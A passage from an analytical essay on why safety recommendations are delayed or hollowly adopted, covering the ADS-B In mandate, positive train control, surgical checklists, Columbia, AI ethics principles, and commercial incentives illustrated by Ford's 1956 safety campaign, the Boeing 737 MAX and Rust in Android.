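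In February 2026, the day before the House of Representatives voted, the Pentagon withdrew its support. Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?* quotes its reasons as "unresolved budgetary burdens" and risks to operational security. House leaders were using a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and the vote was 264 to 133. Two thirds of the 397 votes is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 397 \approx 264.7,$$

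so the bill failed by one vote.

House members had their own objections. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transport committee, wanted to spare private aircraft the expense. In April the House instead passed the ALERT Act. According to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*, the bill also set a deadline of 2031 at the latest, but allowed portable receivers as an alternative. The airline pilots' union wanted equipment built into airliner cockpits. The NTSB complained in February 2026 that the bill as introduced would not implement many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In, but later said that a revised text addressed them. That approval is a little surprising given the board's findings on the helicopter's tablets, although a portable receiver connected to the pilot's headset could meet its demand for audible alerts.

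On 17 November 2026, leaders of the two transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft with ADS-B Out. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that they had not settled the military provisions, and AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle* adds that the deal did not yet have a bill text. In early December, AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* described the military provisions as still unfinished, so there was still no law almost 19 years after the board's letter. If Congress passes one and keeps the 2031 deadline, the interval from letter to deadline will be nearly 24 years.

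### Positive train control

American railways have already been through the whole process with positive train control, a system that compares a train's position and speed with the limits ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains running into work zones or through wrongly set switches.

The NTSB traces its campaign for automatic train control to August 1969, when two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year it asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, to study the technology. In 1990 the NTSB put automatic train control on its first list of "most wanted" improvements, but the FRA still did not require it nationally.

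On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. On 16 October, the president signed a law requiring positive train control. Congress could move this fast because both chambers had passed versions of a rail safety bill before the collision.

The law gave railroads until the end of 2015. They had to find radio frequencies, put up thousands of antennas, and make their systems compatible, since one company's locomotives often run on another's track. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission delayed many of the antennas for reviews of their effects on historic and tribal sites. As the deadline approached, several railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than break the law. Congress moved the deadline to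 the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. In December 2020 the FRA announced that the system was operating on all roughly 57,500 miles of route that needed it.

In December 2017, two years after the original deadline for positive train control, a passenger train derailed at DuPont, Washington, after taking a bend much too fast. Three passengers were killed. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the derailment.

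### Was the delay a mistake?

The railroads had complained about the cost for years, and the regulator's own figures supported them. In its final rule of January 2010, the FRA estimated the cost over 20 years at \$9.5 billion to \$13.2 billion and the safety benefits at \$440 million to \$674 million. (The ranges depend on how heavily one discounts future money.) At the higher end,

$$\frac{13{,}200}{674} \approx 20,$$

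so the system cost about twenty times what it was expected to save. By Hand's reasonable-care test, nobody would owe such a precaution. The FRA issued the rule because Congress had ordered it to.

A rough check gives benefits of the same order of magnitude as the official figure, which suggests that the FRA had not simply understated them. The NTSB has counted a little over 300 deaths since 1969 in accidents that positive train control could have prevented, or about six a year. The FRA valued each life saved at \$6 million, so preventing six deaths a year for 20 years would be worth \$720 million before discounting, not counting injuries and damage.

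Supporters of the mandate had two replies. They argued that the system would also let railroads run trains more efficiently, and some estimates put these gains in the billions, but the railroads disputed them. The other reply resembles Hansson's argument about lifeboats. Freight trains carry chlorine and other poisons through cities, and past accidents may not include the worst that could happen. One can calculate how bad the missing accident would have to be. Costs exceeded benefits by about \$12.5 billion, and

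$$\frac{12.5\text{ billion}}{6\text{ million}} \approx 2{,}100.$$

The mandate's benefits would therefore equal its costs if, over 20 years, it prevented one gas release that killed about 2,100 people, or removed a one-in-ten chance of a release that killed 21,000. In 2005, a train ran through a wrongly set switch in Graniteville, South Carolina, and the escaping chlorine killed nine people. A railway disaster on the scale of Bhopal is conceivable, but it would have to be reasonably likely to justify the mandate.

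The money could also have gone elsewhere. Trains in the United States kill several hundred people a year at road crossings and on the tracks, and positive train control prevents hardly any of these deaths. The railroads might not have spent the same billions on safer crossings, but it is still hard to call the FRA's reluctance before 2008 a failure, particularly as satellite positioning and digital radio were not yet usable when the board first asked for the system. The delays after 2008 are easier to criticise, because Congress had by then decided that the system was worth building, and each extension left passengers at risk.

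The same test leads to a very different conclusion for Route 4, where the delay was a failure by almost any standard. Moving a line on a chart takes little effort, and aircraft were coming dangerously close to each other several times a month.

Whether an ADS-B In mandate is worth its cost depends on who has to buy the equipment. If each life is worth \$13 million, close to the Transportation Department's recent figure, and a mandate would prevent one collision like the Potomac accident every 20 years, the 67 lives saved are worth about \$870 million. This would justify spending up to about \$174,000 on each of 5,000 airliners, but only \$8,700 on each aircraft if 100,000 aircraft of all kinds had to comply. The benefit of including small aircraft is larger than this, because they also collide with each other. Even so, Graves had a reasonable point about private owners, and cheap portable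 receivers are a sensible way to address it, provided that the pilot can hear their alerts.

### What keeps a recommendation waiting

In both cases, one group would pay to protect another. Railroads paid for the brakes that protect commuters, and aircraft owners would pay for receivers that protect passengers. ADS-B has a further difficulty, because a receiver is useful only if others broadcast, and broadcasting is useful only if others can receive. The NTSB found that even if the helicopter had been broadcasting, the jet's crew would have had no better warning, because the jet had no receiver. Owners therefore have a reason to wait for each other, and the obvious solution is a mandate for everyone.

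The people who would pay for a precaution also know who they are. A railroad can calculate what the precaution would cost and lobby against it in Washington, whereas the passengers who would die in a future collision don't know that they need someone to lobby for them. The rarity of accidents makes this worse, since a regulator can refuse a precaution for many years without an accident. The victims of the Potomac collision did have advocates in their families, who stood beside the senators at the Capitol in November 2026.

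Several agencies could also block the remedy even though preventing train or airliner collisions was not their job. The Federal Communications Commission was protecting historic sites, and the Pentagon was protecting its budget and its secrets, which are legitimate concerns. The FAA's position is more awkward because it both regulates safety and runs air traffic control. The NTSB criticised the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving, and the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted the controllers' proposals for the helicopter route.

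Attention also fades, sometimes quickly. Congress ordered a rule on ADS-B In and repealed the order six years later. In December 2025, less than eleven months after the collision, the House passed a defence bill that would have let military officers waive the broadcasting requirement in Washington's airspace. Homendy called the clause "an unacceptable risk to the flying public", as Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate* reports.

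New disasters ended the stalemate in both cases, but most disasters do not have this effect. Rail collisions at Chase, Maryland, in 1987 and Silver Spring, Maryland, in 1996 killed 16 and 11 people, and neither led to a national mandate for positive train control. The Alaska collision did not lead the FAA to require ADS-B In. Chatsworth and the Potomac collision killed more people, and both happened after someone had worked out a remedy. Congress had a rail bill nearly ready in 2008. In 2025 the controllers' proposal to close Route 4 was more than a decade old, and the standards for ADS-B In had been complete since 2014.

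However, a disaster is a poor guide to which remedy deserves the money. Chatsworth led Congress to require a system that would have stopped that train, at a cost of billions, while the far more numerous deaths at crossings continued. Since the Potomac collision, Congress has argued for two years, mostly about equipment. The FAA's plan to update its other helicopter charts, some of which may contain the same kind of conflict as Route 4, has attracted much less attention.

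## How a rule can be followed on paper and change little

Positive train control is fairly easy to check, because a train that passes a red signal either stops by itself or doesn't. Many other safety rules concern how people work, such as what a surgical team confirms before it operates, or who may question a launch. An organisation can adopt such a rule, report that it complies, and go on having much the same accidents.

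### Why organisations separate policy from work

Sociologists trace the idea of decoupling to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). In many organisations, the official rules and departments bore little relation to the daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of these rules and departments because the public, the courts or their funders expect it. A hospital with the approved committees and procedures looks responsible, attracts money and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not its patients do any better.

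Rules that satisfy everyone's expectations tend to be general, but patients and machines vary, so following such a rule to the letter can make the work slower or worse. Managers could reject the rule, but they would lose the support it brings. Admitting that the rule doesn't fit the work would discredit it, and promising reform would imply that the present arrangements are wrong. Meyer and Rowan argue that it is easier to keep the rule and let staff work as they think best. Managers then have a reason to inspect lightly, because a thorough inspection would record where the work departs from the rule, and outsiders often prefer not to look too closely either.

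Policy and practice can separate without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan thought that relying on good faith might be the most reasonable way to get work done under rules that don't fit it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

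Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to decouple formal rules from practice mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can inspect a high-school graduate. Safety is probably also hard to judge, because a plant will usually get through the year without an accident whether or not it maintains its safeguards.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, divide decoupling into two kinds:

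- In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the policy says. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied large US corporations that adopted plans to buy back their own shares when they were under pressure to show control over their managers. Some bought the shares, but for others the plan remained largely symbolic.
- In means–ends decoupling, people do what the policy says, but it does little for the purpose behind it. Suppose every technician at the robot factory takes a yearly course on the dangers of the cage. The attendance records are complete and accurate, but the gate still opens while the motors have power, and injuries continue at the same rate.

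Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more serious of the two. They argue that it makes organisations more complicated, keeps them constantly reforming and diverts money from their main goals. It is also harder to detect. An inspector visiting the factory can find out whether the courses take place, but would have to compare injury rates to learn whether they help.

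### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has received any antibiotics needed.

In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients treated before the hospitals introduced it with other patients treated afterwards. Deaths fell by almost half. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme within weeks. From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often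 they used a checklist.

The Ontario requirement allowed researchers to test the checklist across a whole province. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations during a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with those during a three-month period afterwards, leaving out the three months immediately before and after adoption. They adjusted for the patients' age and health and the type of surgery.

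| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario, 101 hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Reason for adoption | Hospitals took part in a WHO programme | Many adopted shortly before public reporting began |

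Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant, but that does not prove that the checklist saved nobody. If the fall in the death rate was real, it amounts to

$$0.0006 \times 106{,}370 \approx 64$$

fewer deaths in three months. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. In the eight-hospital study, the percentages imply about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. Numbers that small give a rough interval of their own, from a fall of 17% to one of 65%. A true fall of just under a fifth would therefore fit both studies, although neither would have suggested that figure alone. For complications they clearly disagree, because the Ontario data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 10%, and the eight hospitals reported one of 36%.

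### Why the two studies disagree

Many critics of the Ontario study thought the hospitals had not really used the checklist, which would make this a case of policy–practice decoupling. In the first half of 2013, almost all of the province's 97 large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures. A nurse in the same operating room often decided whether the team had completed the checklist. More than a third of the hospitals introduced it in April 2010, three months before public reporting began, which suggests they were motivated more by the deadline than by enthusiasm for the checklist.

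Direct observation gives some support to the critics. For *Measuring variation in use of the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Russ and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to five English hospitals. On average, teams checked about two thirds of the items. At least one team member was missing in more than 40% of cases, and in more than 70% the team did not stop and concentrate on the checks. Worldwide figures show a similar gap between adoption and use. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study from Chile, reports that more than 4,100 hospitals had introduced the checklist, of which 1,790 were actively using it.

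In their reply, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had considered that the checklist might not work very well. If so, this would be a case of means–ends decoupling. Some items, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had been routine in North America for decades. The reported benefit was also larger than the combined benefit of the items on the list. Before-and-after studies are weak evidence because they count any other improvement over the same period as an effect of the checklist.

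They also pointed out that hospitals use the checklist most often for low-risk patients and tend to skip it in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients with a completed checklist will make the checklist look more effective than it is. This is a good objection to some studies, but probably not to the eight-hospital one, which enrolled patients consecutively. The Ontario and eight-hospital studies both compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so other factors could have hidden a benefit in Ontario or produced one in the eight hospitals.

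Too short a follow-up is a less convincing explanation, because Urbach and colleagues got similar results over longer periods and the eight-hospital study collected all its data within a year. Poor training is not an obvious explanation either, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or something similar. The mix of patients matters more, since about 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, which rarely causes death, so the checklist had few deaths to prevent. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant.

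The best later evidence comes from Norway, where Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals, in random order, and compared departments that had it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could be chance. The random order makes it much less likely that some other improvement explains the drop in complications, although two hospitals in a research project may take more care than hospitals under a provincial mandate.

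Most of the other evidence is weaker. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found improvement in some but not others. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviewed 13 studies, none of them randomised. In *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, a survey of Ethiopian health facilities, checklist use was associated with fewer deaths, but this may be because better-run facilities are more likely to use checklists.

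Judging by the Norwegian trial, the checklist probably reduces complications when teams use it properly. Whether it prevents deaths is less certain, and the original claim that it halves them was probably overstated. Ontario's result seems to reflect both a smaller effect than people expected and careless use of the checklist. Nobody can now work out how much each contributed, because the province collected reports of compliance and did not observe the teams. The ministry could have learned much more, at little extra cost, by requiring hospitals to start using the checklist in a random order.

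### How a working safeguard wears away

A safeguard can also work well at first and then decay. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains this as gradual drift. Instructions never cover every detail of a job, so people try small variations in how they do it. Workers favour variations that save effort, and managers favour those that save money. Pressure towards caution is rarely as steady, so the work moves towards the limit of what is safe.

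Having several layers of protection can make this worse. If one layer is missing, the others still prevent the accident, so nobody notices. Suppose a dangerous situation arises ten times a year, and each of three independent safeguards fails to stop it once in 100 times. With all three in place, the expected number of accidents per year is

$$10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{100{,}000},$$

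or one in 100,000 years. If the staff stop using one of them, it becomes one in 1,000 years, and if they stop using two, one in ten years. Even then, they have about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without an accident. Meanwhile, they save the time that the two safeguards used to take, so experience seems to confirm that they were right.

Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. He traces the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable, and the company had moved it to a port where the crew had to dock differently. Managers were also pressing crews to work faster. Each decision made sense to someone trying to save money or time, but none of these people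 could see how many other protections were already gone.

Rasmussen based this account on accidents, so the objection about the 50 chemical plants applies to it, because companies that drifted just as far without an accident do not appear in court reports. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, but the simulation was built on his account, so it shows only that the account is consistent. There is little doubt that drift happens, but it is hard to measure how common it is.

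He thought that widening the safety margin might achieve little, because people adapt and use up the extra room, and that safety campaigns help only while they last. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He thought that staying close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. In the robot example, this would mean a display that shows the line's manager which gate switches the staff have disabled.

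### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA had more reason than most organisations to guard against drift. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the seven people aboard. Insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and damaged the shuttle's left wing.

In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had accepted one of the main lessons of 1986 largely on paper. The Rogers Commission had recommended an independent safety office under an official who reported directly to the head of the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff at the space centres still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

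NASA's original design rules for the tank also clearly prohibited it from shedding foam that could damage the shuttle, but the board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. As with the O-rings, each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, and managers came to treat it as something to repair between flights. Foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster in October 2002, and NASA kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests.

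Both of Rasmussen's pressures were present. Inflation and budget cuts had reduced the shuttle programme's purchasing power by about 40% in ten years, and the remaining staff faced a fixed deadline of February 2004 for an important section of the space station. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan, who wrote *The Challenger Launch Decision*, helped with the investigation, so the board may have been inclined to look for similarities. But the funding of the safety office and the record of lost foam do not depend on her interpretation.

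The lesson about the booster joint lasted much better. NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, and it caused no further accidents in the rest of the shuttle programme, which ended in 2011. A new joint stays in place when managers change or budgets shrink, but an independent safety office needs money and support every year. Lessons about organisations are therefore harder to maintain than lessons about parts, though they can prevent a wider range of accidents.

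### Ethics principles at AI companies

Principles for ethical AI development are especially easy to adopt on paper. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published such principles, and many resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (meaning that people can understand what a system does and why).

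Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, warns that the resemblance to medicine is misleading because AI development lacks four things that make medical principles effective.

1. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. An AI company's main legal duty is to its shareholders.
2. Medicine has a long record of what counts as good conduct, which it has revised after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable record.
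3. Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and detailed codes. Most methods for building values into software have been studied at universities, where nobody has to launch a product.
4. A doctor can lose the licence to practise. A programmer who is expelled from a professional association can carry on working.

Everyone can support a principle such as "fairness", but people with different political views will want different things from a fair system. Their disagreement becomes clear only when somebody has to write the requirement. Mittelstadt therefore argues that agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements people derive from it, and that each step has to be defended separately. He adds that developers who sign a code without enforceable duties improve their reputation at once without giving anything up.

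Studies of other professions support Mittelstadt's doubts. He cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. Another study he cites found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students.

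However, medicine is a less impressive model than Mittelstadt's comparison suggests. Ontario's hospitals had all four advantages, and their checklist still didn't measurably reduce deaths. These advantages probably help, but they don't guarantee that a rule will work.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies focused on product launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

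Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, studied the common recommendation that developers consult the people a system will affect. They analysed 56 guidance documents, which recommended consultation for goals such as sharing power, anticipating risks and improving public oversight. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed 10. Companies did consult people, but mainly for commercial reasons, such as making the product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. This is close to means–ends decoupling, because a company can truthfully report that it consults people even if the consultation does little to achieve the goals in the guidance.

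Interviews are limited evidence because frustrated people may be more willing to talk, and none of these researchers measured whether the products were more harmful as a result. But ethics staff have little to gain from saying that their own work is ineffective, so their account is more credible than a company's published principles.

### Can endorsement come first?

An organisation that endorses a principle for the sake of appearances may still end up following it. Critics can quote its public statement, and sympathetic employees can cite it when they ask for a budget. Meyer and Rowan themselves noticed that people who keep up appearances often also commit themselves to making things work in practice.

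*From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method largely for show, while officials went on making decisions in the old way. The agency later hired more staff who believed in the method, and they eventually began to use it. This is good evidence that endorsement can lead to practice, but it comes from one agency, and the change took years. Ethics staff at AI companies could have the same effect, since many of them have their jobs because their employers endorsed ethics principles.

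NASA endorsed the lessons of Challenger and then drifted away from them. Dutch regulations require healthcare organisations to run their own risk management systems, but de Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) report that hospitals have not always done enough to put this into practice. They quote a statement that ends, "And if there is a problem, dear inspectors, we will call you." Mittelstadt points out that endorsing principles can also weaken the pressure that might have changed practice, because it gives legislators a reason not to pass a law.

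Research on codes of ethics suggests that enforcement matters most. When nobody outside an organisation enforces a principle, putting it into practice depends on employees who believe in it and stay long enough to gain influence, as they did in the agency Tilcsik studied. The reorganisations that Ali and colleagues describe make this less likely at technology companies.

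## How commercial incentives select which principles are built

Employees who believe in a safety principle have more success getting it built if it also makes money. Companies tend to build the profitable principles first, whether or not those prevent the most harm.

### A company's version of the reasonable-care test

Hand's reasonable-care test compares the burden of a precaution with the whole expected loss, no matter who suffers it. A company that considers only its own accounts makes a narrower comparison. It adopts the precaution if

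$$A + f \times \Delta p \times L > E + D + K.$$

On the left, A is the profit from any added sales, L is the total loss in an accident, f is the fraction of that loss the company would bear, and Δp is how much the precaution lowers the chance of an accident. On the right, E is the expense, D is the cost of any delay, and K is the capability cost in money.

Take a precaution that costs \$4 million a year in all and lowers the yearly chance of a \$10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. In dollars, society gains

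$$0.001 \times 10\text{ billion} = 10\text{ million}$$

a year, so under Hand's test the company owes the precaution. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, it gains \$1 million a year and declines. If the precaution also brings in \$5 million of profit from new customers, the company gains \$6 million and adopts it, although the danger to everyone else is the same as before. Without those customers, the company would have to bear more than 40% of the loss before the precaution paid for itself, which is one argument for laws that shift losses onto firms.

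A loss of capability can reverse the decision again. If the precaution slows the product enough to lose the company \$3 million a year, the total cost is \$7 million, and the company declines even with the new customers. The company's test can also approve a reassuring feature that has no effect on accidents, because it brings in \$5 million, even though the feature fails Hand's test.

Individual managers may see even less of the benefit. This precaution prevents one accident in 1,000 years on average. A manager who stays for five years has about a 0.5% chance of being in the job when it prevents one, but has to find \$4 million for it in every budget.

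| Effect on the product | Examples | When a company is likely to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds capability | A programming language that prevents security holes and saves time; training chatbots on human feedback | Even if it would bear none of the accident losses |
| Roughly neutral | A car door latch that holds in a crash | If it is cheap, or if customers or rivals notice it |
| Costs capability | Least privilege for AI agents; extra training for pilots | If it would bear much of the loss, or if someone compels it |

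Three products from different industries show how well this model works.

### Ford's safety campaign of 1956

American carmakers in the early 1950s competed on styling and horsepower. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, describes Ford's attempt to compete on safety as well. Ford's engineers had begun crash research in 1951. In 1955 they compared accidents involving 81 cars with seat belts and 81 similar cars without, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

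Ford fitted its 1956 models with stronger door latches, a rearview mirror less likely to scatter glass, and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under a driver's chest. Belts and dashboard padding were optional, and Ford supplied them at cost. Putting five belts in each of 1.5 million cars, at \$5 a belt, would have cost Ford \$37.5 million. That was more than its entire advertising budget of \$21.8 million, a third of which it set aside to promote safety. Carmakers at the time rarely had to pay for crash injuries, so f in the model was close to zero and the decision depended on sales.

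Chevrolet, which advertised speed, outsold Ford that winter. In late January 1956, Ford's top management told its publicity department to play safety down. Many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford museum's note on one of Ford's advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

The sales figures do not support that conclusion. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% that year, compared with 26.6% for the industry, and its market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford reported that 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts (Ronan also gives 11% for belts). By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month, and it ran short.

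Safety seems to have sold about as well as a fairly popular accessory, which was not enough to beat Chevrolet, so Ronan's conclusion that safety does sell goes a little too far. The comparison with power steering overstates demand for padding, which cost only \$16. Ford might have done worse without the campaign, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own. Some Ford officials believed that safety had sold an extra 200,000 cars, but there is no way to check this. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* offers a more modest explanation, that most buyers took no notice.

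Ronan also repeats consumer advocate Ralph Nader's claim that executives at General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's owner, pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes would put people off driving. If the claim is true, the executives feared for the whole industry's sales, which the model leaves out.

Ford kept the safety features when it dropped the slogan. This fits the model, because a better latch works without any effort from the driver, while belts were harder to sell because drivers had to fasten them. Another carmaker, Nash, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. The true number must be much lower, because that estimate assumes belts would have saved 20,000 people a year from the start, which would have required nearly everyone to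 have belts and wear them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Ford would have paid for belts to protect other people from losses. Boeing had far more of its own money at risk with the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Authorities grounded the aircraft, and Boeing lost billions of dollars, as Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

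Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down when it seemed too high. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* explains that each time, false data from a single sensor made MCAS force the aircraft into repeated dives. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Aviation engineers had accepted for decades that one faulty part should not be able to bring down an airliner.

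Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and it wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model without simulator training. This would make the aircraft cheaper to operate and help win orders. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to take at least \$1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, according to a congressional report quoted by AirInsight, an aviation news site.

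For every 100 aircraft, that discount would have come to at least \$100 million. A loss of \$10 billion outweighs it if the chance of the loss is more than

$$\frac{100\text{ million}}{10\text{ billion}} = 1\%.$$

If Boeing's managers had thought there was even a 2% chance of a disaster that the training would prevent, the training would have been in their own financial interest.

Boeing appears to have thought the risk from MCAS was much smaller than it was. It assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation in about four seconds. CBS News reports that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded this, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and the rules did not require it to. In 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual.

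The model assumes the change in probability is known, but in practice a company has to estimate it. The discount was set by contract, while the estimate of the danger depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots react. Managers under pressure to avoid the discount had a reason to accept an assumption that made the danger look small. Greater liability might not have helped much, because a company will not spend money to prevent an accident it considers practically impossible, even if it expects to pay for any accident that happens.

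The 737 MAX was also supposed to alert its pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had certified this alert as a standard feature, as Business Jet Traveler notes. But the software tied the alert to an optional display, so it did not work on about 80% of the fleet. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, Boeing chose to delay the fix for three years, until 2020, and did not admit the problem until after the first crash.

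This was probably a software mistake and not a plan to charge extra for safety, but Boeing chose to leave it uncorrected. The alert might not have saved either flight. The pilots would have known that a sensor was wrong, but not that MCAS was pushing the nose down, and the manual did not mention MCAS.

The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report containing the congressional findings, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). A report by one party deserves some caution, although the contract and the simulator results do not depend on the staff's opinions. In AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, the committee's chairman complains that both Boeing and the FAA had judged the certification "compliant".

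### Memory-safe programming languages

Programmers using C and C++ can easily write code that stores data past the end of the space reserved for it or uses memory after releasing it. Attackers can exploit these errors to take over a machine. The danger was well known by 1988, when a student's program spread through thousands of computers, partly by overflowing such a space. Programmers still kept using both languages for operating systems.

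Safer languages already existed, but programmers had to give up some capability to use them. Java, for example, manages memory automatically while a program runs, which takes time and gives the programmer less control over the hardware. Rust, a newer language, does most of its checking before the program runs. Its compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, tracks which part of the program is responsible for each piece of memory and rejects code that breaks the rules. Programmers keep nearly all of the speed and control of C++.

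Google has published the results of using Rust in Android, its operating system for phones. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, according to *Rust in Android*, a report from Google's Android team (Vander Stoep, 2025). The usual share in the industry is about 70%.

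Rust also saved time. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google's own developers added very little Rust to Android before 2023, but in the first three quarters of 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's older code has about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single vulnerability, which Google caught before release, in roughly 5 million lines. A count of one is consistent with an expected count as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, but even that would be a roughly 900-fold improvement. A more serious problem is that people have had much longer to find errors in the older code. The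 true ratio could therefore be well below 1,000, but the improvement is unlikely to be small.

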